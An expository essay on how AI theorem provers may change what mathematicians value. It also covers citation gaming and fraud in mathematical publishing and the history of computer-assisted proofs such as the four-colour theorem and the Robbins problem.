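A committee that inferred a concept from every hard theorem used to be right nine times out of ten. It is now wrong more than four times out of five, although people work the same way they did before. The number of concepts in this example has doubled, but they are harder to find. Someone reading theorems at random now has to read between five and six, on average, to find a concept, where one was nearly always enough before.

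The committee could keep the old 90% by considering only theorems that people proved without help. This would work only while it could identify those theorems, and Bessis expects that doing mathematics without AI will become as unthinkable as doing it without the typesetting system LaTeX. The share would also stay at 90% if 810 of the machine's 900 theorems brought concepts, and theorems would then be as good a proxy as before.

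That rate is difficult to measure because when a proof is unreadable, we can't tell whether the machine reached the theorem through a huge number of ordinary steps, without any new concept, or whether the proof contains an excellent idea that nobody has identified yet. Bessis's argument about careers works in both cases, since the theorem does not show that a person understands something new. His broader claim, that machines can solve problems long before they can build concepts, depends on the first case being the usual one.

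### The Overhang

A machine may also draw on concepts that people have already built. Bessis calls all the results that could come from connecting what is already in the literature the "Overhang". For example, one mathematician states a problem, another invents a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem and takes the credit. Most of these connections go unnoticed because a professional mathematician has typically read only a few hundred of the millions of papers, less than 0.1%, whereas developers can train a language model on nearly all of them.

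His example is again the divided Garside categories. While tidying up what felt like a stroke of genius, Bessis found that it was essentially equivalent to a construction that Marcel Bökstedt, Wu-Chung Hsiang and Ib Madsen had published in 1993. Their construction came from algebraic K-theory, a distant field that attaches sequences of groups to number systems and spaces. A circle with evenly spaced marks illustrates the shared idea. With three marks, only turns by multiples of a third of a circle carry the marks onto one another. With six, turns by a sixth do so as well, although the circle has not changed. Bökstedt, Hsiang and Madsen subdivided combinatorial versions of spaces that have this kind of rotation, and Bessis had done the same to Garside categories.

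The abstract of the 2006 preprint already names their construction, so the match does not depend on his memory, though the order of events does. His remark that a good language model might have spotted the similarity early and beaten him to the result also depends on his memory, and it is a guess. He still regards the discovery as the high point of his career and no longer cares much whether the idea was original.

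A mathematical connection can leave a question open. John McKay noticed that 196,883 + 1 = 196,884. The first number came from the study of the Monster, an enormous finite group, and the last from modular forms, a family of highly symmetric functions. Nobody knew why the two subjects would be related, and other mathematicians found the suggestion so ludicrous that it became known as moonshine. Richard Borcherds won a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving that the connection was real.

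Bessis expects the Overhang to be "absolutely gigantic", but he knows of no serious attempt to theorize it and admits that its size is impossible to chart. At least one result from 2026 looks like part of the Overhang. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI had proved a statement by the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it.

The Overhang is hard to reconcile with the idea of a cryptographic proof, because if a person can solve a famous problem by noticing an old concept in a distant field, the solution never guaranteed that the solver had invented anything. Bessis answers that people who make such connections usually introduce new concepts and questions along the way, which later mathematicians can connect in turn. A machine that only found connections would use up the existing ones without adding material for more. He fears a "sad new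 deal" in which people do the slow work of maintaining the literature while AI systems beat them to every theorem it makes possible.

### Go, chess and mathematics

The essay's immediate trigger was a speech by Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. Hinton said that mathematics is particularly easy for AI because it is "a closed system", like Go or chess. He expected AI to become much better at it than people within perhaps ten years. In mid-2026, Fortune reported him arguing in more detail that an AI in a closed system can generate its own conjectures, test them and learn from its failures.

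The comparison works well for proving theorems, because a proof assistant checks an attempted proof as impartially as the rules of chess determine a checkmate. Hinton's ten-year forecast may have been too cautious, and so was Bessis's. In *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis recalls that while preparing a seminar talk for 18 November, he expected AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, possibly as early as 2027 or 2028. The announcement came two days after the talk.

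Bessis objects that the comparison leaves out how mathematics differs from Go and chess, which are finite games between two players who can both see the whole board. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that such games have optimal strategies, and each game ends with a result. Mathematics has no final position, and people are still working out its rules. Bessis asks who has lost if an AI "wins" at mathematics, since the only other player is human thought.

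Another reader of the essay objected to the word "closed" for a different reason. Mathematicians have never agreed on a single set of rules, and some have done serious work without principles that Mathlib takes for granted, such as proof by contradiction. Kurt Gödel also showed that no consistent, listable system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can settle every question about whole numbers. Both points are correct, but they hardly limit a prover working within Lean's axioms on questions those axioms can settle.

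The choice of definitions and questions is a more serious gap in the analogy. Testing a conjecture can show whether it is true, but not whether it was worth stating. Hinton could answer that an AI might learn to judge that too, for instance by keeping the definitions that shorten many later proofs, which would be a machine's version of the later use that Gutiérrez describes. Bessis sees no barrier in principle, writing that "There is nothing magical about the human brain". He thinks artificial systems will probably surpass people in every kind of mathematical creativity at some point. He and Hinton disagree mainly about how directly that would follow from success at proving theorems, and about whether it would make sense to call the result a victory.

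### Moving the goalposts

Bessis argues that mathematicians were saying theorems were never the point long before AI gave them a reason to say it. He admits that it sounds like an excuse when they say it after an AI proves a famous theorem. But Thurston had been saying it since the 1990s, and Bessis said it in his book *Mathematica*, written about five years before the essay. He traces the complaint back to 1628, when René Descartes accused the ancient Greek geometers of publishing their results and hiding their method. Longo was also writing about how to evaluate research, not about AI, when he wrote in 2014 that science "is not problem solving, it is theory building".

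Given these dates, Thurston and Longo can't be accused of inventing a new goal after losing at the old one. The dates are a weaker defense of the profession as a whole, which, if Bessis is right about the honor code, went on awarding jobs and prizes mainly for theorems. Bessis accepts this and speaks of a "product recall", because in his view mathematicians sold a false idea of their subject to billions of people. The professor who disputed the honor code also disputed this claim, arguing that 99% of the planet never had any idea what mathematicians do.

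Some replies to AI change the standard after a machine has met it. After the Riemann proof, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede proposed, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that an argument counts as a proof only if people can share it and gain understanding from it. On that definition, a derivation could pass every checker and still not count as a proof. Bessis doesn't need to redefine the word, because he can grant that the machine has proved the theorem and still ask what anybody has learned.

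Some mathematicians still think that the whole point of mathematics is to "solve previously unsolved problems". For them a theorem is not a proxy, and a machine that produces a thousand theorems has done a great deal of mathematics. Bessis disagrees, but he concedes that his view is only an opinion. By November he was more confident, although no experiment could show what mathematics is for. He listed the claim that we have been wrong about mathematics for 2,300 years among the theses he could defend "in a scholarly manner", and kept these separate from three "personal hunches" about the future.

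The two sides can argue more usefully about what an unreadable proof is good for. Bessis says such proofs, even when correct, are not "accretive", meaning they add nothing to the mathematics that people build on. He expects formal mathematics to split into two layers, the curated Mathlib and a "Mathslop" of theorems whose proofs no human has understood. One of his reasons is that errors in human proofs tend to be fixable, because the author was following a meaningful idea. His own work supports this. Deligne found a missing case in one of Bessis's earlier papers, which Bessis corrected in the Garside preprint, and the rewritten section of the K(π,1) paper follows the same argument as the version the referees could not get through. But being fixable matters much less once a proof assistant has checked every step.

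"Adds nothing" is also too strong. Mathematicians can cite a theorem without having read its proof, and any results already shown to follow from it become theorems too. Bessis allows that unintelligible proofs may have "significant residual value". He goes further for applied work, though not for the Riemann hypothesis. He thinks it would be rational to spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two.

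## Counting papers and citations in mathematics

Bessis fears that AI provers will make hard theorems a poor guide to new ideas. But many of the people who hire mathematicians, fund them or rank their universities count papers and citations instead of judging theorems. These counts are much easier to inflate, and some mathematicians were inflating them long before AI could prove any famous result.

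A paper receives a citation when another paper lists it as a reference. The h-index combines a person's number of papers with the citations to each. Someone has an h-index of 4 if four of their papers have at least four citations each, but they do not have five papers with at least five. Committees that want to judge a paper by its journal often use the impact factor, the average number of citations that the journal's papers from the previous two years receive in the current year. If a journal published 100 papers in those two years and they receive 150 citations this year, its impact factor is 1.5. If the editors then pressure contributors to add two references to those 100 papers in each of 50 new papers published this year, the impact factor rises to 2.5, although none of the 100 papers has improved.

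*Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller, Schilders and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of pressure among many abuses. A working group of the International Mathematical Union (IMU) and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (ICIAM) wrote the report.

Citations also affect university rankings. Clarivate, the company that runs the citation database Web of Science and calculates impact factors, publishes a yearly list of Highly Cited Researchers. Clarivate says the Academic Ranking of World Universities (the Shanghai ranking) has used its data for more than two decades. A university can therefore climb the ranking by hiring people on the list, or by persuading them to name it as their main employer. The working group cites reports in the newspaper El País that some Saudi universities paid Spanish scientists to lie about their main employer.

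### Clarivate drops mathematics

Clarivate builds its list from papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. Mathematicians publish less than most scientists and cite fewer papers, so the threshold in mathematics is low. In *Clarivate returned Mathematics to the list of Highly Cited Researchers (HCR), but…*, Podlubny gives the threshold as 9 citations for a paper from 2024 and 42 for one from 2021. Suppose ten friends each publish a paper in 2024, and each then writes a second paper citing the other nine friends' papers. All ten original papers would have 9 citations and count as highly cited. A researcher needs several such papers to make the list, but the friends can repeat the exchange every year. The same exchange would make little difference in a field with a threshold of 200 citations.

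In November 2023 Clarivate left mathematics off its Highly Cited Researchers list. Clarivate (2023) explained that small increases in publication and citation distort the picture of a field like mathematics, which makes it "more vulnerable to strategies to optimize status and rewards". In Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025), David Pendlebury, the company's head of research analysis, said that a single topic had taken over the category and that it "had all the markings of people gaming".

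The working group examined the list from 2019, which named 89 mathematicians. Eleven gave their main affiliation as China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics programme. Stanford had three. Edward Dunne, then executive editor of the database Mathematical Reviews, had found that only five of the 89 had won any of 29 major mathematics prizes. None worked mainly in algebra or geometry.

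Dunne also compared self-citation rates. For the median person on Clarivate's list, 15.6% of references were to their own earlier work. The median was 7.9% for prizewinners and 7.0% for the 1,000 most-cited authors in Mathematical Reviews, which mathematicians curate. A high rate does not prove misconduct, because someone working on a narrow topic may have few other people to cite. But the 1,000 authors were also selected by their citations, and their median was close to the prizewinners', which suggests that the choice of database matters a great deal.

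China Medical University fell from the world's top 300 in the Shanghai ranking in 2022 to the top 500 in 2024. The working group suspects this was because Clarivate had dropped mathematics. That is plausible, though the report does not rule out other causes.

### Rings, mills and very large journals

In a citation cartel, members agree to cite one another whether or not the work is relevant. Docampo (2026), in *The Signal and the Noise*, looks for cartels by dividing a researcher's citations by the number of papers that cite the researcher. For most established mathematicians the ratio is between 1.1 and 1.6, because a paper that cites them usually cites one or two of their works. Docampo found one researcher with 12,064 citations from 3,619 papers, a ratio of 3.3, and another with a ratio above 5.

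His most striking example is a review of membranes for removing carbon dioxide from gas. It cites one mathematician 35 times and another 20 times, although their highly cited papers are about inequalities for functions such as elliptic integrals. The review cites one batch of these papers for the claim that membrane contactors don't suffer from dripping or foaming. The references are plainly irrelevant, but they don't show who arranged them or whether anybody paid.

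Some people sell citations. In summer 2024, a broker with an anonymous address offered a colleague of one of the report's authors a "thank you fee" for citing papers on a list. Paper mills sell whole articles, or a place on the author list. Some of these articles contain what investigators call tortured phrases, which appear when software rewords or translates a text badly. In one collection, "partial differential equation" has become "halfway differential condition" and "fuzzy logic" has become "fluffy rationale".

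By December 2024 the Retraction Watch database held 1,009 retracted articles whose main field was mathematics. Some of these retractions may correct honest mistakes, but seven of the 89 people on the 2019 list appear in the database, mainly for plagiarism, duplication or suspected use of a paper mill.

Open-access journals that charge authors a fee have their own reason to publish too much, since they earn more with every paper they accept. One such journal, *Mathematics*, published 84 papers in 2017 and 4,954 in 2023, by Docampo's count. The working group puts the 2023 figure above 6,000 and the journal's yearly revenue at about 10 million Swiss francs. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the field, published 28 papers in 2023.

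From 2023 to 2025, 229 papers in *Mathematics* reached the top 1% by citations, against 10 in the *Annals*. A university that counts such papers would tell its staff to publish in *Mathematics*. But by Docampo's figures, the *Annals* published only 91 papers in those years, so about 11% of its papers reached the top 1%, compared with 1.7% in *Mathematics*. The citations contain information about quality here, but counting highly cited papers hides it by ignoring how many papers each journal published.

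Percentages can mislead too. Docampo compared universities by the share of their papers in the top quarter of journals by impact factor. Ajman University in the United Arab Emirates scored 85%, Princeton 48% and Oxford 36%. More than half of Ajman's papers were in journals from MDPI, the publisher of *Mathematics*, compared with about 1% at Princeton and Oxford.

### Repairs since 2023

In *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), the working group recommends that governments allocate money based on expert assessment and discourage the use of university rankings. It also recommends that universities judge people by their best papers and stop requiring a set number of publications for a doctorate. Sorger (2025) sent the recommendations to the IMU's member organizations in *IMU AO Circular Letter 12/2025*, after the leaders of both bodies had endorsed them. Neither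 body can compel a ministry or a university to follow them.

In *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics*, Schubotz and Solovej (2025) urged European mathematicians to report serious irregularities. They also recommended the free database zbMATH Open as a guide to which journals are sound.

Clarivate restored mathematics to its list of highly cited researchers in November 2025, with stricter filters. It now removes highly cited papers by people it excluded the year before, so that those papers no longer count towards their co-authors' selection (Clarivate, 2025). According to Retraction Watch, the company excluded about 2,400 people across all fields, 432 of them for publishing implausibly often. Clarivate also asked Docampo to test its choices in mathematics with his own algorithm, and the two methods agreed.

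The new list still had faults. Clarivate announced 60 mathematicians, but Podlubny counted 65, and 17 of them had not confirmed that the publications in their profiles were theirs. The entry for one Tokyo mathematician led to the profile of a materials scientist with the same name. Wil Schilders, ICIAM's president and a member of the working group, found few pure mathematicians on the list. In a talk also titled *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, Schilders (2026) added that Terence Tao, one of the most influential living mathematicians, does not consistently appear on such lists.

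The 2026 edition of the yearly list names 6,802 researchers across all fields, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Three JGU physicists among the world’s most-cited researchers* (2026).

### A job with two tasks

Rewarding what is easy to count could do harm even if Clarivate could remove every cheat. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using a model of a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure.

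One of Holmström and Milgrom's examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how careful or helpful the builder is. For a fixed wage, the builder is content to put in a certain amount of effort and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for a sensible mixture. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort into speed, because an hour spent on speed is no harder than an hour spent on care and pays better. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worthless, so the best bonus is zero, even though the owner values speed and can measure it.

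Mathematicians are less extreme because many of them enjoy explaining things. Suppose one has ten days to divide between proving theorems and writing definitions and explanations. The first day on either task gives her 10 points of satisfaction, the second 9, the third 8, and so on. Without outside incentives, she spends five days on each. If her department adds a bonus worth 4 points for every day on theorems, she spends seven days on theorems and three on explanation. The theorem days are then worth from 14 points down to 8, the explanation days from 10 down to 8, and another day on either would bring only 7. With a bonus of 8 points, she spends nine days on theorems.

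Suppose also that her colleagues can't use a theorem without an explanation, so we measure the benefit to them by multiplying the two numbers of days:

| Bonus per theorem day | Days on theorems | Days on explanation | Benefit to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The department sees theorem work rise by 80% and concludes that the bonus is a success. Her colleagues get barely a third of what they had, although every theorem is true and she has cheated nobody. The size of the loss depends on our multiplying the days spent on theorems by the days spent on explanations. If theorems were just as useful without explanations, we would add the days instead, the total would always be 10, and the bonus would do no harm. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that multiplying is closer to how mathematics works.

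Holmström and Milgrom also found an important exception, when work on one task makes the other easier. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, their formula for the best bonus is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ is the value of a little more work on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ describes how work on one task changes the effort needed to do more of the other, and C₂₂ describes how fast the unmeasured task becomes tiring. If B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and C₂₂ = 1, the best bonus is 0 when the tasks compete for attention (C₁₂ = 0.5) and 2 when they help each other (C₁₂ = −0.5).

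According to Bessis, proving theorems and developing concepts helped each other before AI, so rewarding hard theorems also encouraged work on concepts. If an AI prover can prove the theorems without those concepts, the two tasks begin to compete, and the same reward starts to draw effort away from definitions.

Another remedy in the model is to give the measurable task to one person and the unmeasurable task to another. Some mathematicians could prove theorems while others explained them, much as Jaffe and Quinn wanted to separate speculation from proof. But the topologists at Orsay who tried to explain Thurston's 1976 theorem got stuck, so this would work only if provers, human or artificial, gave the explainers enough to work from.

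### Fraud, bent effort and loose measures

Selling citations is fraud, and filters, retractions and sanctions can reduce it. The mathematician with the bonus is doing honest work, but has shifted it towards what is counted. So has somebody who splits one good paper into three thin ones, a habit known as salami-slicing. No filter will catch them, because each paper is genuine, and only a change in the rewards would help. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026), a book review, reports the book's contributors' view that heavy reliance on metrics encourages gaming "even among otherwise honest researchers".

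A measure can also be a poor one from the start, even if nobody changes their behavior to score well on it. Nine of the 65 mathematicians on the 2025 list are the main developers of deal.II, a software library for solving equations numerically. Podlubny points out that they share a series of eight papers, one on the library's design and seven on new versions. Users ought to cite the software, and it may well deserve its reputation, but the citations show that it is widely used, not that these nine developers are among the most influential mathematicians in the world.

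Another example is *A new definition of fractional derivative*, by Khalil and colleagues, which had 2,831 citations in the Web of Science by January 2026. For a smooth function, their derivative of order one half at a positive number t is the usual derivative multiplied by √t. For t² at t = 4, the usual derivative is 8 and the new one is 2 × 8 = 16. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, the mathematician Fatiha Alabau-Boussouira argued that the paper largely paraphrases classical calculus. Her judgement can be disputed, but the citation count doesn't show whether it is right.

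The working group warns that predatory journals, which take fees without proper review, let people publish supposed proofs of famous conjectures. A proof assistant such as Lean could expose the false ones, but it would not stop anyone from splitting a correct result into five papers or seeking promotion by proving theorems that nobody needs.

### The case for counting

Somebody still has to decide who gets a job or a grant, and the working group accepts that evaluation is necessary. Reading every candidate's papers takes time and expertise that a small department may not have. Expert judgement also favours people the experts know. A candidate from an obscure university, without a famous supervisor to write a letter, can at least point to a number calculated the same way for everyone. Counting can also improve journals. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, a study of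 journals that trade citations, observes that competition for impact factors also makes journals more selective.

Citation counts can be improved somewhat. The algorithm that Docampo is developing with L. Cram gives more weight to citations from respected sources. Journals gain reputation when mathematicians at respected institutions cite them, and institutions gain it when papers in respected journals cite their work. The algorithm finds scores for both that are consistent with each other. It counts only citations from mathematics journals, so the membrane review would contribute nothing.

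Docampo tested the method on 150 winners of prizes or major grants and 150 researchers with more than ten highly cited papers each. The prizewinners and grant holders took 88 of the top 100 places, and the highly cited group took 95 of the bottom 100. The separation is impressive, but prizes and grants also tend to go to people at institutions that the algorithm rates highly, so both the awards and the ranking may partly measure institutional prestige. The method also gives up some protection against favouritism, since a candidate from an obscure university now gets less credit for citations from colleagues at similar places.

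Clarivate itself does not recommend relying on counts alone. After the 2025 exclusions, the company told Times Higher Education that the numbers showed a need for "deep qualitative review alongside any quantitative assessments" (*‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list*, 2025). A committee could follow that advice by using citations to question its own preferences. Before rejecting a stranger whom many unconnected mathematicians cite, it should read the stranger's papers.

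## The four-colour theorem and other early computer proofs

The IMU and ICIAM working group recommends judging mathematicians by their best papers, which assumes that somebody can read those papers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, but nobody could read the whole proof because a computer had done part of the work. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours, provided each country is in one piece. Countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie suggested this in 1852, while colouring a map of the English counties.

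### Kempe's plan

All the proofs so far develop a plan that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. If some maps needed a fifth colour, we could choose one with as few countries as possible, and every smaller map would need only four. Kempe wanted to remove one country from the chosen map, colour the rest with four colours, and then put the country back and colour it with one of the same four. This would show that the map didn't need a fifth colour, contradicting the assumption.

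This is easy if the country has at most three neighbours, because a colour is left over. Suppose it has four, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. Start at the red neighbour and collect every country you can reach without leaving red and blue territory. If this chain does not include the blue neighbour, swap red and blue throughout it. The red neighbour turns blue, and red is free for the missing country. If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it forms a closed loop with the missing country and separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of green and yellow countries can't cross that loop, so you can swap green and yellow on the green neighbour's side to free up green.

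Kempe also showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. We can assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner. We give each country with k borders a "charge" of 6 − k. If the map has V corners, E borders and F countries, the charges add up to 6F − 2E, because each border belongs to two countries. Three borders meet at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, then makes the total 12. Since the total is positive, at least one country has a positive charge, and so has at most five borders.

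The remaining case was a country with five neighbours. Kempe tried to handle it with two simultaneous swaps, but in 1890 Percy Heawood noticed that the swaps can interfere with each other. Heawood used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours suffice.

Later mathematicians kept the plan and replaced the troublesome single country with groups of adjacent countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if we can extend any four-colouring of the rest of the map to it, swapping colours first if necessary. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem.

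Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, shows how to prove that a set is unavoidable, using a 1904 result of Paul Wernicke's. If every country has at least five borders, then somewhere a pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Suppose instead that every neighbour of a pentagon has at least seven borders. Each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of borders, and the charges total 12. Each pentagon then gives a fifth of its charge to each neighbour, which leaves pentagons and hexagons with charge 0. A heptagon starts at −1 and would need six pentagons among its seven neighbours to end above 0, but then two of those pentagons would touch. An octagon starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and larger countries fall further short. No country ends with a positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12, since moving charge around cannot change it. Heinrich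 Heesch later developed this technique, now called discharging, into a general method.

To prove that a configuration is reducible, mathematicians check the colourings of the ring of countries around it. In 1913 George Birkhoff did this for a diamond of four pentagons. Its ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 extend after some colours are swapped. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings.

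### What people did and what the computer did

Heesch thought in the 1940s that a suitable set might contain ten thousand configurations. He and others collected thousands of reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken started with the unavoidable set instead. Heesch had noticed three features that seemed to prevent a configuration from being reducible, so Haken and Appel looked for an unavoidable set of configurations without those features and did most of the testing later. If a configuration took too long to test, they replaced it with others.

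The final version used 487 discharging rules, which Appel and Haken applied by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries. The computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility, using programs written partly by a graduate student, John Koch. The project took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken's preprint listed 1,936 configurations, but many were repeats or contained smaller ones, and the published proof needed 1,482. They estimated that a person working full-time would need five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

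Appel and Haken learned from their program while developing the discharging method for their proof of the four-colour theorem. They remembered that it combined the tricks they had given it into strategies "far more clever than those we would have tried". They carried out the final discharging themselves, so the published argument did not depend on those strategies. Yet people often describe the proof as human ideas plus mechanical labour, and Gamburd (2026) says in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that everyone acknowledged the machine's part to be tedious and not deep.

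### Whether anyone had surveyed the proof

Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto in August 1976 and received polite applause. Many mathematicians there were uneasy about the computer, and some seemed to hope that it had made a mistake. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned this unease into an argument. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof by working through it from beginning to end. As Enayat explains, people could rerun Appel and Haken's program, but nobody could realistically go through all its cases. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like an experiment, and had changed what they meant by a proof.

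Ted Swart, who had been close to a proof of his own, replied that people are no more reliable than computers, because human attention wanders, whereas "Computers do not get tired." Haken distinguished the complete sequence of logical steps from the demonstration that people read. He told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could have printed the steps on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Both replies somewhat weaken the demand that a person go through every case. Tymoczko could still answer that trusting a reliable machine is different from seeing for oneself.

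The part of the proof done by hand caused more trouble than the part done by computer. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) wrote that the computer might be "a necessary evil", but they were more disturbed that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the work done by hand. Jean Mayer had refereed it, but Appel was with him for much of the time to answer his questions. Robertson and colleagues tried to read the proof in 1993 and soon gave up.

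So some able people did doubt the proof, which counts against Thurston's view that the controversy reflected a wish for understanding. But Ian Stewart's complaint fits that view well. He wanted to know why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, and the proof left it looking like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Such complaints continued after the proof had been checked beyond reasonable dispute, which suggests that doubt was not the main problem.

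One head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He said that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the four-colour problem, since nobody could be the first to solve it, and so a decent proof might never come. Jaffe and Quinn later described areas going dead in this way after a famous person claims too much, though here the cause would have been a computer proof. He was wrong about the mathematicians, because several groups went back to the problem.

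### Shorter, safer and longer proofs

Robertson and colleagues decided it would be "more fun" to make their own proof, which took them a year. They followed Appel and Haken's general approach, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They still needed a computer for reducibility, but wrote the unavoidability argument so that a person could check it in a few months, or a computer in a few minutes. They also found a faster way to colour maps. Its running time for a map with n countries is proportional to n², compared with n⁴ for Appel and Haken's method. Wilson estimates that, at a million calculations a second, a map with 1,000 countries would take one second with the new method and more than 11 days with the old one.

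Their proof was shorter and easier to check, but it did little to answer Stewart. Robin Thomas, one of the four, later wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". In 2004 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of their proof, some 60,000 lines long, and checked it in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. This made the theorem more certain but did not further explain why it is true.

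Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, made the proof longer to make it more uniform. Earlier proofs sometimes had to alter a configuration before showing that it was reducible. Steinberger used only configurations that can be shown to be reducible by colour swaps without such alterations, and needed 2,822 of them.

The largest change came in 2026, when Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues found a new proof with more than 8,200 configurations, published in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one place where a map can be reduced, near a country whose charge is still positive after discharging. Inoue and colleagues also found such places in "flat" regions, where the charge is zero, as in a honeycomb of hexagons. They proved that the number of separate places grows in proportion to the size of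 the map. Some contain a reducible configuration, and others have a short ring of countries that also allows a reduction.

A program can therefore simplify a large map in many places at once, which reduces the time to colour a map of n countries from about n² to about n log n. *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution* (Nield, 2026) reports that a second paper had reduced it to n by November. A map with ten times as many countries now takes about ten times as long to colour, instead of a hundred times.

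This at least partly answers Stewart. Reducible configurations look much less like a lucky accident if they occur almost everywhere in a large map, although we may still wonder why they are so common. The discovery may also help with maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, because these maps have flat regions too. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that the team is working on such maps.

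The new proof depends more heavily on the computer than any before it. The unavoidability argument covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which the program sorts into manageable groups. A machine with 256 processor cores does all the checks in a couple of hours, and Inoue and colleagues write that "no human needs to look at our configurations". They use a computer wherever the code is easier to understand than the same case analysis by hand. This is a good reply to Tymoczko, because people can survey the program even if they cannot survey what it does.

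Inoue and colleagues have not given a formal proof, partly because they would need a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++. Their proof therefore has a weaker guarantee of correctness than Gonthier's, although it gives the most insight so far. It also has by far the most configurations, so a proof's length is a poor guide to how much people can learn from it.

Mathematicians have also used discharging on other problems. *A Proof of Nash-Williams' Conjecture* (2026) includes a discharging argument about networks in which every point connects to at least three-quarters of the others. It helps show that one can assign weights to the triangles in such a network so that, for every line, the weights of the triangles containing it add up to 1. The argument has no reducible configurations and nothing to do with maps. On Avigad's account, being able to apply a method to a new problem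 is a large part of understanding it, and people could do this with discharging although none of them had gone through Appel and Haken's cases.

There may also be a more conceptual route. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) uses algebraic tools related to physics to give the first new proof in 111 years that Birkhoff's diamond is reducible. But it treats only one of the 633 configurations and offers no replacement for discharging. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the 2026 team, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer and will never stop thinking about it.

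### Robinson, McCune and proof by search

Appel and Haken could say why they wanted each configuration tested. Other programs search for whole proofs, and many of them use resolution, a rule that John Alan Robinson published in 1965. The rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". To prove a theorem, a program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

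Suppose the axioms are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. To prove that Socrates is mortal, the program assumes that he is not. It writes the first axiom as "x is not human, or x is mortal" and sets x to Socrates, so that "Socrates is not human" cancels against the second axiom. This leaves "Socrates is mortal", which contradicts the assumption.

This example is easy to follow because it has one variable. In serious problems the program matches long expressions with many variables, and one application of the rule can replace many ordinary steps. Robinson intended this. Logicians had kept their steps small so that a person could grasp each one at once, and he saw no reason to limit a computer in the same way. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) quotes the historian Stephanie Dick, who says that resolution was "not based on any known human practice" and was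 hard for people to understand. Robinson later worried that resolution had helped drive mathematicians and researchers in automated reasoning apart.

William McCune's program EQP had the most famous early success. In October 1996 it settled a question from 1933 about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If + stands for "or" and n for "not", Herbert Robbins's equation is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

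You can check that this holds whenever x and y are each true or false. Robbins wanted to know whether all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from this equation and the rules that neither the order nor the grouping of terms joined by + matters. EQP, which worked by replacing expressions with equal ones, proved that they do. It ran for about eight days and used some 30 megabytes of memory, according to *Meet the Robinson* (hardmath123, 2015).

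EQP's proof had 17 steps, and McCune later cut it to eight. A patient reader can check all of them, so Tymoczko's objection does not apply, but the reader can't see why anybody would take those steps. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) describes the proof as one of a vast number of possible sequences, which a program searches for one with the right ending. People usually make a guess, find that it doesn't help, work out why and use the reason to make a better guess. EQP's proof contains no such reasons. Ingo Dahn published a more readable version in 1998, which he had to work out by hand.

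In a 2022 essay that Gamburd quotes, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh suggested that mechanized proof might matter even to mathematicians who never use it, because machines and concepts "compete for a similar function". A good concept lets a person handle many cases at once, while a computer can often go through them one by one. By this reasoning, Appel and Haken's computer did work on the four-colour theorem that a better concept might have done, which made finding that concept less urgent.

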